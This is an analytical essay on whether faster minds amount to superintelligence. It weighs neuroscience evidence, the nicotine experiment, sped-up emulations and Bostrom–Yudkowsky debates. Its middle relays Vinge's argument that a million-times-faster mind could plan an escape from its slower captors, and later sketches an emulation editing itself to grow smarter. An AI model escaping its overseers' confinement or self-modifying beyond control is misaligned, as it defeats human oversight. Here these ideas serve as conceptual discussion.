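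Humans don't stand out on other measures of neural speed either. Flies and some birds can see flicker in a light that looks steady to a person, and some electric fish have neurons that fire hundreds of times a second continuously. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that pyramidal neurons, the main output cells of the human cortex, can't sustain rapid firing.

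Humans have faster neurons than rodents on two measures, however. Goriounova and colleagues report that spikes start more abruptly in human neurons, which can therefore respond to faster changes in their input. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* adds that human synapses, the junctions between neurons, recover from use three to four times faster than those of rodents and pass on information at up to nine times the rate of a mouse's. Human ancestors may therefore have gained some speed along with their other advantages. But the comparison with chimpanzees matters most for Yudkowsky's argument, because they are the close relatives that humans outperformed, and differences from mice don't show whether chimpanzee neurons are slower than ours.

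### What faster neurons would have cost

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they also take up space, which can cancel the benefit. An absence of extremely fast neurons in humans would therefore be weaker evidence against the importance of speed than if evolution could have supplied them without this drawback. If a brain of length *L* consisted entirely of *N* myelinated fibres, each of length *L* and width *d*, the fibres would take up a volume of about *NLd*². The brain's volume is about *L*³, so *L* is about *d* times the square root of *N*. Doubling the width of every fibre would double the speed of its signals, but it would also double the brain's length. Signals would take the same time to cross the brain, which would be eight times as large. With bare axons, whose speed rises only with the square root of their width, signals would take about 40 percent longer.

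This calculation is rough, because real brains contain much besides long fibres, but it suggests why animals have a few giant axons for emergencies instead of a brain full of them.

The axon design that is best for speed differs from the one that is best for saving energy, according to *Proposed evolutionary changes in the role of myelin*. *Saltatory Conduction along Myelinated Axons Involves a Periaxonal Nanocircuit* describes a possible compromise between the two in mammals, where a narrow fluid-filled space between the axon and its myelin slows the signal but helps supply the axon with fuel. The space may also allow other kinds of signalling, so a faster axon without it might work less well.

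Yudkowsky's own account of evolution gives a further reason for caution. An animal's body divides its energy among the brain, the immune system and everything else. If an extra unit of energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour animals that shifted energy there from the brain. The benefit of each further unit would then fall in the immune system and rise in the brain until the two were about equal.

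The same reasoning applies to speed. At such a balance, the last unit of energy that human ancestors put into faster neurons benefited them about as much as the last unit they put into larger brains. Their neurons were not the fastest in the animal kingdom, but this shows only that still more speed was not worth the extra resources. We can't infer from this the total benefit of speed, or how many resources an engineer should put into it when the tradeoffs are different.

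The tradeoffs are very different in computers. Signals in electronic circuits travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, more than a million times as fast as in the fastest vertebrate axons. The fastest shrimp axon is only about twice as fast as a vertebrate's, so we can't learn from animals what happens when a good brain becomes a thousand or a million times faster. Yudkowsky's remark shows that modest differences in neural speed don't determine which species is cleverest, but not that very large differences would be unimportant.

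### Bigger brains and better wiring

The most visible change in human ancestry was that the brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Sperm whales are a problem for explaining intelligence by brain size, since their brains weigh several times as much as a human's.

Biologists often count neurons instead of weighing brains, because neurons are more densely packed in some brains than in others. A medical review, *Influence of HIV infection on cognition and overall intelligence in HIV-infected individuals*, gives the human total as 86 billion. But neurons can differ greatly in their connections, which a count doesn't measure. Goriounova and colleagues report that pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the human cortex have dendrites, the branches that receive signals, three times as large as those of macaques or mice. These human neurons also receive twice as many synapses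 as the same cells in rodents. Larger dendrites change which signals a neuron can combine, though they are not in themselves a better algorithm.

Yudkowsky's argument that better algorithms made larger brains worth having depends on how valuable further thinking was. The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves its algorithms so that it can do the same work with 19 percent. If people already think well enough to outwit any deer, more thought brings them no more food, and selection will favour a smaller brain that saves the energy.

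When lighting becomes cheaper, people may instead use so much more of it that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of brains that human evolution followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the benefits of a larger brain outweighed its drawbacks while brains were growing, but weaker evidence that better algorithms were the reason. Brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, which would make it easier to fuel an organ that uses so much energy, or because life in larger groups made cleverness more useful. Either change could enlarge the brain without improving how it worked. *New report*, a short summary of the argument, says the increase in benefits is "presumably" due to better wiring. That seems about right, since the wiring of human neurons does look different.

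If his inference is correct, it should apply to speed too. Better algorithms would have made each additional spike more useful, as well as each additional neuron, so selection could then have favoured faster neurons. The differences between human and rodent neurons are consistent with this but don't prove it. Size, speed and algorithms may therefore have evolved together, each making the others more valuable, rather than selection favouring better algorithms over speed.

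The benefit of a better algorithm can depend heavily on the brain that runs it. Yudkowsky gives the example of human ancestors limited to brains the size of a spider's. A better algorithm would have helped them very little, because it would have run on so few neurons. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread through a population and is half as likely to spread at all. If a tiny brain had made every improvement a thousand times less useful, most of them would never have evolved.

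He admits that we can infer little from the fourfold increase about how much a still larger brain would add. Large heads make childbirth difficult, which may explain why brains stopped growing even if bigger ones would have been far more intelligent. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived childbirth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent evolutionary history.

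Differences among living people do not settle the question. Brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with measured IQ, so it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. Even this modest link may not be causal, because childhood nutrition or parasites might affect both. John von Neumann was far more productive than an average scientist, though his brain was apparently less than twice the normal size.

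Von Neumann also had only one child. Selection depends on surviving descendants, not mathematical discoveries, so evolution could have stopped favouring an ability long before the ability stopped being useful to science. This limits what we can infer about both algorithms and speed.

### Was it culture?

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no human brain could have done it alone. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can use language and writing to build on what others have learned. If these advantages explain most of humans' success, then their dominance is weak evidence of how much better one human brain is than one chimpanzee brain.

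Yudkowsky compares the problem to working out why an investment portfolio gained 20 percent in a year. The more the stocks contributed, the less the bonds can have contributed. Similarly, the more of human success we attribute to numbers and writing, the less we can attribute to better algorithms in each brain.

One reply is that the effects of individual intelligence and culture can't be separated in this way, because people had to be intelligent before they could invent writing and science. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between their brains, they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. This seems right, but it shows only that individual intelligence was necessary. A small improvement in each brain might have been enough to make culture possible, and culture could then have produced most of the later progress.

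A sceptic can add that this gain happens only once. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's numerical example, a hundred million people can't share any knowledge, so the best project has one person's thinking behind it. If each person could use 1 percent of everyone else's thinking, the best project would have the thinking of about a million people behind it. Perfect sharing would raise this to a hundred million. The first 1 percent of sharing therefore multiplies the total by about a million, while the remaining 99 percent multiplies it by only a hundred. If humans have already made the first gain, no later improvement in communication will multiply the total by as much.

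Yudkowsky objects that the printing press seems to have brought civilization much larger gains than speech or writing did. Under the sceptic's model, it should have mattered less, because people could already share knowledge before it was invented. The example is suggestive, but trade, population and scientific method also changed in the centuries after printing, so it is hard to know how much the press contributed. He also suggests that humans may be barely across the threshold, since machines could share complete skills instead of describing them in words.

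Another possible threshold concerns the kinds of ideas a mind can grasp. Humans can think about the number thirty-seven, but chimpanzees apparently can't represent it. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. The novel's future contains many human-level minds on fast computers but no superintelligences, because there is no higher kind of thinking.

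Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument from communication. A mind that could rewrite its own code might give itself a new way of representing each problem it met, which humans can't do. He thinks the best argument for a limit would be an "end of science", in which human-level understanding is enough to discover nearly everything useful in the physical universe. People seem able to understand every future technology they can now imagine, but he points out that this is weak evidence, because a technology that required a better mind to understand might also require one to imagine.

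Together, these thresholds suggest a serious alternative to his account of evolution, in which humans succeeded because there were many of them, they could share knowledge, and they had just enough general intelligence to understand algebra. If so, all of these gains lie in the past, and we would have no reason to expect better algorithms in a machine to produce another advance as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans.

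Yudkowsky replies that every discovery is in some sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice. New gains have kept appearing anyway, and he sees no reason for them to stop at the human level. He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way across rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent. His doubt gets some support from the fact that culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species able to build a technological civilization would probably have done so before it had time to evolve much further.

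This makes it unlikely that humans are near the limits of thought, but it doesn't show how difficult the next improvement would be. Yudkowsky concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a supposed one-time gain. The cultural explanation thus weakens his use of human dominance as evidence for better algorithms in individual brains, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for speed, because chimpanzees with faster neurons would still lack language.

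### Do quicker people think better?

Comparing people with one another partly avoids the problem of culture, because the participants all belong to one species and often to one society. Psychologists have studied the relation between mental speed and intelligence for more than a century. In the simplest experiments, they measure reaction time, for example how long someone takes to press a button after a light appears. In others, two lines appear briefly before a second image covers them, and psychologists measure inspection time, the shortest exposure that lets a person reliably tell which line is longer. Inspection time has the advantage that people don't have to respond quickly.

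On both measures, faster people tend to have higher IQs. The correlation is moderate for inspection time. For reaction time, *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites an analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants, which found strong correlations between short reaction times and general intelligence. General intelligence, or *g*, is a statistical measure of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

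This is the largest body of evidence in favour of speed, but it doesn't show that speed makes people intelligent, because a healthy brain might be both faster and better at reasoning. Schirner and colleagues mention research in which reaction time was the second most important predictor of death, after smoking. Quick reactions in a button-pressing test don't themselves prolong life, so reaction time probably reflects the general condition of the brain or body. They also note that people who train to become faster don't improve on tests they haven't practised.

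#### Neurons from surgical patients

Goriounova and colleagues looked for the connection in individual neurons. They studied 46 patients who had surgery for epilepsy or tumours deep in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. To reach the diseased area, surgeons removed a small block of apparently healthy cortex. Within 15 minutes the tissue reached a laboratory, where the researchers kept its cells alive in thin slices and recorded their spikes. The patients had also taken IQ tests, usually in the week before surgery, and scored from 62 to 125.

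The researchers recorded spikes from 129 neurons in 31 of the patients and measured how steeply the voltage rose at the start of each spike. The steepness of the first spike in a series had a correlation of 0.41 with IQ. When the neurons fired 20 to 40 times per second, the correlation was 0.46. At those rates, spikes from patients with IQs above 100 kept 84 percent of their original steepness on average, compared with 74 percent for the other patients.

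This is the most direct evidence that faster neurons accompany higher intelligence, but the sample was small. With 31 people, a correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. The patients also had neurological disorders, although the researchers found no relation between the neurons' properties and the age at which epilepsy began, its duration or the frequency of seizures.

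It is also hard to tell whether speed is the relevant property. In 25 patients, the total length of a neuron's dendrites correlated with IQ at 0.51, slightly higher than any of the correlations for spikes. In the researchers' computer models of 72 neurons, those with longer dendrites produced spikes that started faster. The largest could follow an input that changed 400 to 500 times per second, while the smallest began to fail at about 200. A larger neuron can thus pass on more detail about its input without firing more often. In the terms used here, that is partly an improvement in quality, because the brain may do more with each step rather than complete more steps.

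#### The nicotine experiment

Researchers can test whether mental speed raises intelligence, or is only correlated with it, by making people faster and checking whether they also become more intelligent. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tried this with nicotine patches in *Faster, but not smarter*. The experiment was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the people testing them knew who had nicotine and who had a placebo. In a memory task, participants saw a short list of items and then decided whether another item had been on it.

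Nicotine shortened participants' reaction times and the delay before the P3, a brain wave that typically appears about a third of a second after an important stimulus. But the researchers found no effect on intelligence test scores, and concluded that their results contradict theories that greater speed causes greater intelligence. They suggested that some structural property of the brain makes people both faster and more intelligent.

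The experiment's numbers make this conclusion less secure. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports that 47 people each took both nicotine and the placebo. It gives effect sizes as omega squared, roughly the share of the variation that the drug explains.

| Measure | Effect size (omega squared) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.08 | 0.026 |
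| Delay of the P3 wave | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Intelligence test score | 0.05 | 0.078 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The result for intelligence narrowly missed this threshold, and the estimated effect was more than half as large as the one on reaction time. The experiment therefore does not show that nicotine has no effect on intelligence, and a larger one might have found an effect. The abstract does not state whether scores were higher or lower with nicotine.

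Nicotine also affects more than speed. In *Evidence for positive allosteric modulation of cognitive-enhancing effects of nicotine*, it made people faster on a test of attention and helped them detect more targets. By contrast, Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes an experiment in which 24 non-smokers answered faster but less accurately. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* reports on another experiment, in which nicotine helped the people with the lowest scores and impaired those with the highest. If nicotine increases speed but disrupts some participants' thinking, the average result could hide a benefit of speed. Even a drug that affected nothing but speed would change it only slightly, so we could not use it to learn what a thousandfold increase would do.

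#### Slow answers to hard problems

Schirner and colleagues examined data from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large American study of brain connections. Participants with a higher *g* were faster on two simple tests of processing speed, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25, but slower on a test of 24 visual puzzles that require finding the rules behind a pattern. On the puzzles, *g* correlated at 0.50 with the typical time for a correct answer, and that time correlated at 0.72 with the number of correct answers.

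The puzzles get steadily harder, and the test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so people with higher scores see more of the hard puzzles. To rule this out as the explanation, the researchers compared times on each puzzle separately. The more intelligent participants were faster on the first eight and slower on the other sixteen.

Guessing may account for some of this difference. The comparison included only correct answers, and a low scorer's correct answer to a very hard puzzle is more likely to be a lucky guess, which takes little time. Still, the correlation reversed as early as the ninth puzzle, when most participants were probably still trying to solve the puzzles.

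The researchers also built computer models of 650 participants' brains and connected each to a small circuit that chose between two options. Two groups of simulated neurons in the circuit competed, and the first group to become active enough determined the choice. When the signals into the circuit were poorly synchronised, one group tended to win early and the circuit made more mistakes. Better synchronised signals let the circuit collect evidence for longer and choose correctly more often.

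This mechanism is plausible, but its link to real brains is weak. Participants whose brain regions were more in sync took slightly longer to solve the puzzles, but the correlation was only 0.13, and there was almost no correlation with *g* (0.02). In one example, the researchers report much higher correlations between participants' puzzle scores and the behaviour of their models (0.77 for accuracy and 0.69 for decision time), but these are based on group averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals and can make a weak relation look strong.

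A slow answer does not necessarily mean slow thinking. The more intelligent participants may have completed each step as quickly as anyone else, or faster, and taken more steps before they answered. A faster mind could take all of those steps in less time, but the puzzles had no time limit, so a shortage of time can't explain the mistakes of participants with lower scores. Those participants could have thought for longer but usually did not. They needed to know how to use the time, or to recognise that they had not yet found the answer.

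In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017) measured people's fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, and gave them a task with several rules. Adding rules made people with lower fluid intelligence perform worse, even though they only ever had to use one rule at a time. Their brains also responded less to the events that mattered for the current rule. The researchers connect fluid intelligence with the ability to divide a complex task into parts and focus on each in turn, which is more like a better algorithm than a faster neuron.

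## Would a human mind run a million times faster be a superintelligence?

Living people differ only modestly in mental speed, so nobody can test a thousandfold increase by experiment, but we can calculate how much time it would give a mind. A whole brain emulation of a capable scientist, with her memories, habits and way of thinking unchanged, would experience about 9 years in an eight-hour working day at 10,000 times human speed, and about 900 years at a million times. *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces Bostrom's rounder figure for the million-fold speedup, a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

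| Activity | At human speed | At 10,000 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a long book | 10 hours | 3.6 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Completing a doctorate | 4 years | 3.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| Proving Fermat's Last Theorem, as Andrew Wiles did | about 8 years | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| Living a long life | 80 years | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| Living a thousand years | 1,000 years | 37 days | 8.8 hours |

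In a day, she could learn dozens of languages, qualify in medicine and law, and read more than any living scholar. She could also work on theoretical mathematics without a laboratory. Yudkowsky gives it as an example of a field where little besides the speed of human thought limits progress. Vinge thought that even this kind of mind would be hard to confine. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly, and expects that a prisoner with years to plan would find a way out. The emulation could plan for five years in less than three minutes of her captors' time.

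However, a person who lived for 900 years would not spend all of them thinking. In 2013 Yudkowsky guessed that the thinking that had changed his views over the previous sixteen years would fit into twenty days of consecutive thought, or much less. At that rate, 900 years would contain only about three years of sustained thought on any one question. The emulation could concentrate better than that if she chose to. She would also save time on education, because she would need only one for the whole 900 years, while each human scientist spends many years at school learning what earlier scientists already knew.

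Yudkowsky's own discussion of time contains a good argument for speed. People of the eleventh century would have regarded much of today's technology as magic. He thinks the difference between them and us is mainly time, because each discovery had to wait for earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Human brains changed little over those centuries, so brains of the same quality can achieve far more if they have long enough. But millions of people with different talents and interests did the work, so a thousand years of one person's life would amount to much less than a thousand years of civilization.

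### The dispute over the word

Bostrom would call a human mind run a million times faster a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky would not. In a mailing list discussion in October 1997, Bostrom asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it were simply sped up enough. Yudkowsky replied that it would if intelligence means raw computing power, but not if it means what he had called "smartness" in an earlier essay.

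In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The emulation would do well at scientific creativity, at least if we measure it by discoveries per day. On social skills, a one-second pause in a conversation would give her more than eleven days to plan her reply, though she might still misread the other person's face. It is hardest to say whether she would be wiser, since she would have the same judgement and more time to use it.

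Neither answer changes what she could do, and both men could accept every figure in the table. They also partly agree despite their different labels, since Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence would, in a vague sense, be the most capable of his three forms because it could solve problems that are practically out of reach for the other two. The substantive question is which problems would remain unsolved after 900 years of human thought, and how much those problems matter.

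### The sped-up dog

At a million times normal speed, Vinge's sped-up dog would live a thousand years in less than nine hours, and few people would expect it to gain any human insight. Bostrom wrote in his *FAQ* that no increase in speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's, and that some people think there could similarly be minds that no human brain could match at any speed. Hutter points out that dogs are likewise more intelligent than worms and not just faster, even if we can't identify exactly what makes the difference.

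Bostrom argues in his book that a shortage of speed or companions can't fully explain what animals lack. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire most human abilities even with intensive training, and ants live in large, well-organised societies without becoming clever. He also mentions people who have a narrow deficit in an otherwise normal mind. People with congenital amusia, for example, have plenty of general brainpower but can't recognise simple tunes, apparently because they lack the specialised circuits this requires.

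More speed would not repair those circuits. But a fast person with amusia could measure the pitch of every note with an instrument, compare the results with thousands of written scores, and name the tune correctly, though she still wouldn't hear it as a tune. Humans can often get around a missing ability by inventing tools and notation, which dogs can't do. The dog example therefore shows that some minds have limits that speed can't remove, but it is weaker evidence that human minds have them too.

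### Paper, time and patience

A result in the theory of computing suggests that human minds might have no such limits. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. A "universal" Turing machine can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough tape and time. According to the Church–Turing thesis, it can carry out any procedure made up of definite mechanical steps.

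In his 1997 message, Bostrom pointed out that anyone of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. He assumed that everything a brain or any finite superintelligence does is computable. A sped-up person who followed the right program would then produce the same output as the superintelligence. He guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise, perhaps a simple neural network design with a simple learning rule. If it were too long, the person could read it from the paper. He also wrote a recipe for making dogs perform at the level of a genius by the same method.

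A person simulating John von Neumann's brain by hand would have to run far more than a million times faster than normal to keep up with him. Yudkowsky's crude estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second. If the person completed one operation on paper every second, simulating one second of von Neumann's thought would take her more than 300 million years. At a million times human speed, it would still take more than 300 years, and she would have to be ten billion times faster again to match his speed. She would also have to write down the state of about 10¹⁴ synapses. With a thousand numbers on each sheet, the paper would make a stack about 10,000 kilometres high.

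People also make mistakes. Someone who gets one step in 10,000 wrong would make about a trillion errors while simulating that second. She could guard against this by doing every step nine times and accepting the majority answer. An error would then get through only if at least five of the nine attempts went wrong, which has a chance of about one in 10¹⁸ per step if the mistakes are independent. She would probably finish without an error, but the work would take nine times as long.

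An emulated person would not need paper, because she already runs on a computer. If the computer can run her brain at a million times human speed, it could presumably run an emulation of von Neumann's brain just as fast, so she would only have to choose the program. Bostrom's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition that she run an appropriate program. Nobody knows what program would produce a superintelligence. In an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know that it wanted unlimited bananas, but would have no idea how to use the computer to get them.

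### Does the person plus the tape understand?

Yudkowsky replied to Bostrom that the program would be superintelligent, not the human, and that it would make no difference whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer carried out the steps. He later made the same point with the example of a person who simulates von Neumann on a paper tape but still doesn't understand linear algebra, because the person's own brain contains no representations suited to the subject.

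He notes that this resembles the standard reply to an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules so well that his answers to questions in Chinese look like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. The reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

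If we accept that reply, the person plus the tape does understand linear algebra. The simulated von Neumann could explain a theorem, notice a mistake in a proof and apply the theorem to a new problem. Yudkowsky's objection refutes the claim that the person has become smarter, but it doesn't show that the combination is less intelligent than von Neumann. His 1997 message suggests he would agree, since in it he attributes the intelligence to the program.

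This doesn't help the case for speed, because the better way of thinking comes from the program on the tape, and the person only runs it. If running a clever enough program made a mind count as clever, a mouse trained to press the right levers would count too. To find out what speed adds, we have to leave the person's own way of thinking unchanged.

Bostrom guesses that someone could memorise the program. That case is harder, because we can no longer attribute the intelligence to a tape outside the person. Searle answered the standard reply similarly, by supposing that the man memorises all the rules and leaves the room. One practical test is whether the person can use the knowledge in her ordinary thinking. If she plans a bridge and doesn't notice that linear algebra would help until she runs the program, she is like a student with a brilliant tutor. The student may do excellent work while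 the tutor is there, and may also learn something.

Learning differs from simulation because it changes the student's own brain. Some people fail to learn linear algebra in several years of trying, but nobody knows whether they would succeed in 900 years. The theory of computation can't settle this because it describes which results a machine can reach by following rules, not how much a human brain can change.

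### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create and understand an explanation of anything that has one. According to the summary of *Ep 35*, an interview with him on a Christian transhumanist podcast, he thinks that nothing in the universe is beyond human understanding. People therefore don't differ in kind from aliens or a superintelligent AI, in his view, but only in speed and memory, which technology could increase.

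If Deutsch is right, a fast enough person with enough memory could match any superintelligence. Yudkowsky's paper tape doesn't refute this, because Deutsch's person would understand the explanations, not just carry out the steps. A similar idea appears in Egan's novel as the "General Intelligence Theorem".

Yudkowsky believes that the Church–Turing thesis inspired Egan's theorem, but he thinks the thesis gives the theorem little support. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. These squares can form a universal Turing machine, so the Game of Life can in principle compute anything a laptop can. Most complex systems can do the same, and nobody would expect them all to discover physics. Deutsch therefore needs a separate reason to think that explanation is universal in the way computation is.

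His interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged him with an American literacy survey in which 21 to 24 percent of adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. The interviewer suggested that if some of them could never explain quantum computing, then not all people are universal explainers. But the survey measured what people could do at the time, and a low score may reflect little schooling or poor English. It doesn't show what the same people could learn in several centuries. Yudkowsky's claim that some people probably can't understand linear algebra has the same weakness.

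In the online forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a commenter raises another objection. A truly universal Turing machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, but people have finite memories and can't erase and reload their brains. Some of the ways humans perceive the world or form sentences may be built in. A limit on how much a mind can hold would then also limit which theories it can consider, so a difference in quantity would become a difference in kind. The commenter admits that AI systems are finite too, though their limits may be less restrictive.

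This objection seems right about unaided brains, but a library or a computer can store almost anything a person forgets, so long-term memory may not be the main problem. Built-in ways of thinking are harder to work around, because a person might never notice them. Bostrom speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it, and compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, another 900 years of the same kind of thought might add little, as philosophers have already had more than two thousand. Progress may also be slow because the questions are very hard, or because some have no answer.

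### Boredom, habits and working memory

An emulation of a human brain would keep the brain's weaknesses. Yudkowsky has to suppose that the person with the paper tape is immortal and never bored, which no real person is. Vinge expected a mind that was merely fast to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years. He also thought that after a few thousand years, or about a day of outside time for the emulation, a mind that never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. Both predictions are guesses, since nobody has lived much beyond 120.

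Habits might cause trouble much sooner. Yudkowsky cites the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If Planck was even partly right, science depends on replacing scientists, and a single mind that thinks for 900 years might spend most of that time defending ideas it formed in the first thirty.

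The emulation's engineers could solve this problem by saving a copy of her at age thirty and restarting from it every forty subjective years, with the notes the previous copy left behind. She would then have about 22 fresh careers in one working day. But each copy would have to study the notes, so she would lose some of the advantage of needing only one education, and every copy would begin with the same assumptions.

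Working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, would not grow either. Bostrom puts it at four or five items, and suggests that a mind with a larger one might immediately grasp relationships that humans can only work through by slow calculation. Extra speed would make up for a small working memory only up to a point. Suppose an engineer has to choose which of 20 optional parts to put in a machine, and any combination of parts might interact. There are about a million (2²⁰) combinations. Checking one a minute would take her about two years, or about a minute if she ran a million times faster. With 100 parts, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and even at a million times human speed she would need far longer than the age of the universe to check them all.

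A good engineer would not check them all. She might notice that the parts form ten groups that don't affect one another, and treat each group as a single item. Grouping like this lets people think about complicated things despite a small working memory, and it takes skill to find groups that work. More time gives the engineer more chances to find them, but she will reject a useful grouping if she can't recognise it.

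Bostrom doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could produce a masterpiece to equal Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. One very fast hack could write and revise for centuries, which the office could not do so easily. The book would probably improve, but only as far as the writer could tell a better draft from a worse one. Hutter observes that many learning programs stop improving however much computing power they get, and the same may therefore be true of people. The value of a millionfold speedup depends heavily on where a human mind would stop improving.

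### Building a smarter mind

Bostrom thinks his three forms of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", because a mind that can't solve a problem might still build another mind that can. A fast mind is best at long sequences of steps that depend on one another. If designing a smarter mind is such a sequence, speed could be a very good way to get one.

Suppose one researcher would need 50,000 years to design a mind of much higher quality than a human's. An emulation of her running at a million times human speed could finish in about 18 days. Ordinary humans would have the same indirect reach if they ever built any form of superintelligence, so they differ from the emulation in how long they would take. In that case, Yudkowsky could be right that sped-up humans are not superintelligences, but the distinction might matter for only a few weeks.

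The argument assumes that a human way of thinking is good enough to design better minds. A sped-up dog has no such indirect reach, because it would never design anything, and some problems might be as far beyond humans as engineering is beyond dogs. There is some reason to think designing better minds is not one of them. Natural selection produced human minds from much simpler ones without understanding anything, so a mind does not always need a smarter designer. The emulation could imitate natural selection by making many variants of a program and keeping the best. But testing each variant would take computer time, which her own speed would not provide.

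She could also experiment on herself. Bostrom notes that digital minds would be easy to edit, and that researchers could, for example, add neurons to one area of an emulated brain to see what happens. At a million times human speed, a month's trial would take under three seconds. If it went badly, she could return to a saved copy. Enough successful changes would make her smarter as well as faster, though she would then no longer show what speed alone can do.

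On Deutsch's view, minds differ from a human's only in speed and memory. If so, the emulation could make herself faster and add memory, but there would be no higher quality of thought to reach. Whether indirect reach adds anything therefore depends on whether Yudkowsky is right that much better ways of thinking exist.

### Where speed ends and quality begins

Hutter doubts that we can draw a clean boundary between speed and intelligence. If a mind speeds up while its surroundings keep their usual pace, it has more time to think about each thing it observes. It should therefore make better decisions, at least until it has inferred everything it can from the information available. Measured by an outside clock, the mind has become more intelligent. But Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, and he leaves the question open.

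One doctor might diagnose a patient by considering two hundred diseases in quick succession and rejecting all but one. Another might recognise the right disease immediately. If both answer correctly within a minute, the patient can't tell which doctor thinks faster and which thinks better.

A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter suggested looking at how minds improve. If a mind becomes 10 percent faster, the time it needs for every task falls by the same proportion. If its methods become slightly better, most tasks may take as long as before, while a few suddenly take much less time. In his example, a program must divide the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Suppose that a quick method always finds a division with at least 84 percent of the maximum number of links, but a client needs a guarantee of 85 percent. If the only alternative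 is to check every division of a 60-member network, the program will need about 18 years at a billion divisions per second. If the quick method improves from 84 to 86 percent, the program will need only moments.

Another participant replied that better quality often produces what looks like more speed, and vice versa. A better method of sorting a list of a million items can cut the work from about a trillion steps to about 20 million, which looks like an enormous increase in speed. An experimenter who works faster can repeat an experiment more often and so make fewer errors, which looks like better judgement.

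These examples make the distinction between speed and better methods less sharp, but they don't remove it. Someone could time the two doctors on many different cases and check whether the ratio between their times is constant. If one doctor took half as long on every case, speed alone would explain the difference. If she were no quicker on most cases but a thousand times quicker on a few, she would probably be using a better method.

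## How much can a fast thinker gain while the world stays slow?

A doctor who thinks a thousand times faster than her colleagues still has to wait two days for a blood test result. How much her speed helps depends on how much of her work is thinking rather than waiting for something outside her mind, such as a laboratory, a chemical reaction or another person. Where the work is mostly thinking, speed can help in a way that adding more doctors can't.

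### What speed adds that numbers don't

Suppose an invention requires twelve discoveries, each of which takes a researcher one year. If the discoveries don't depend on one another, twelve researchers can make them all in a year, and so can one researcher who thinks twelve times as fast. If each discovery builds on the one before, the fast researcher still needs only a year, but the twelve ordinary researchers need about twelve years, because they can't start on a discovery until they've made the previous one.

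If an invention takes twelve discoveries and each builds on the one before, it has a serial depth of twelve. Yudkowsky thinks "serial depth" is a more descriptive name for time when we treat time as a resource. He takes Intel's choice not to double its research staff as a sign that its discoveries have to come in sequence. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also be waiting for other organisations' discoveries.

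Computers can go through extremely long chains of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ successive steps in a day. People talking nonstop for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would have made only about 10¹² remarks. A factory process with even a million successive steps would take far too long and cost too much to run.

Brains have much less serial depth. Under the hundred-step rule, a person can perform at most about a hundred successive neural steps a second, or fewer than nine million a day and about 250 billion in an eighty-year life. The processor can therefore perform as many successive steps in a day as a person could in about 400 lifetimes. This comparison overstates the processor's advantage, since one of its steps may be a single multiplication, while billions of neurons can work at once during each step in a brain.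 But even if a program needed a million successive processor steps to do the work of one neural step, it would think more than ten times as fast as a person, provided enough processors shared the parallel work.

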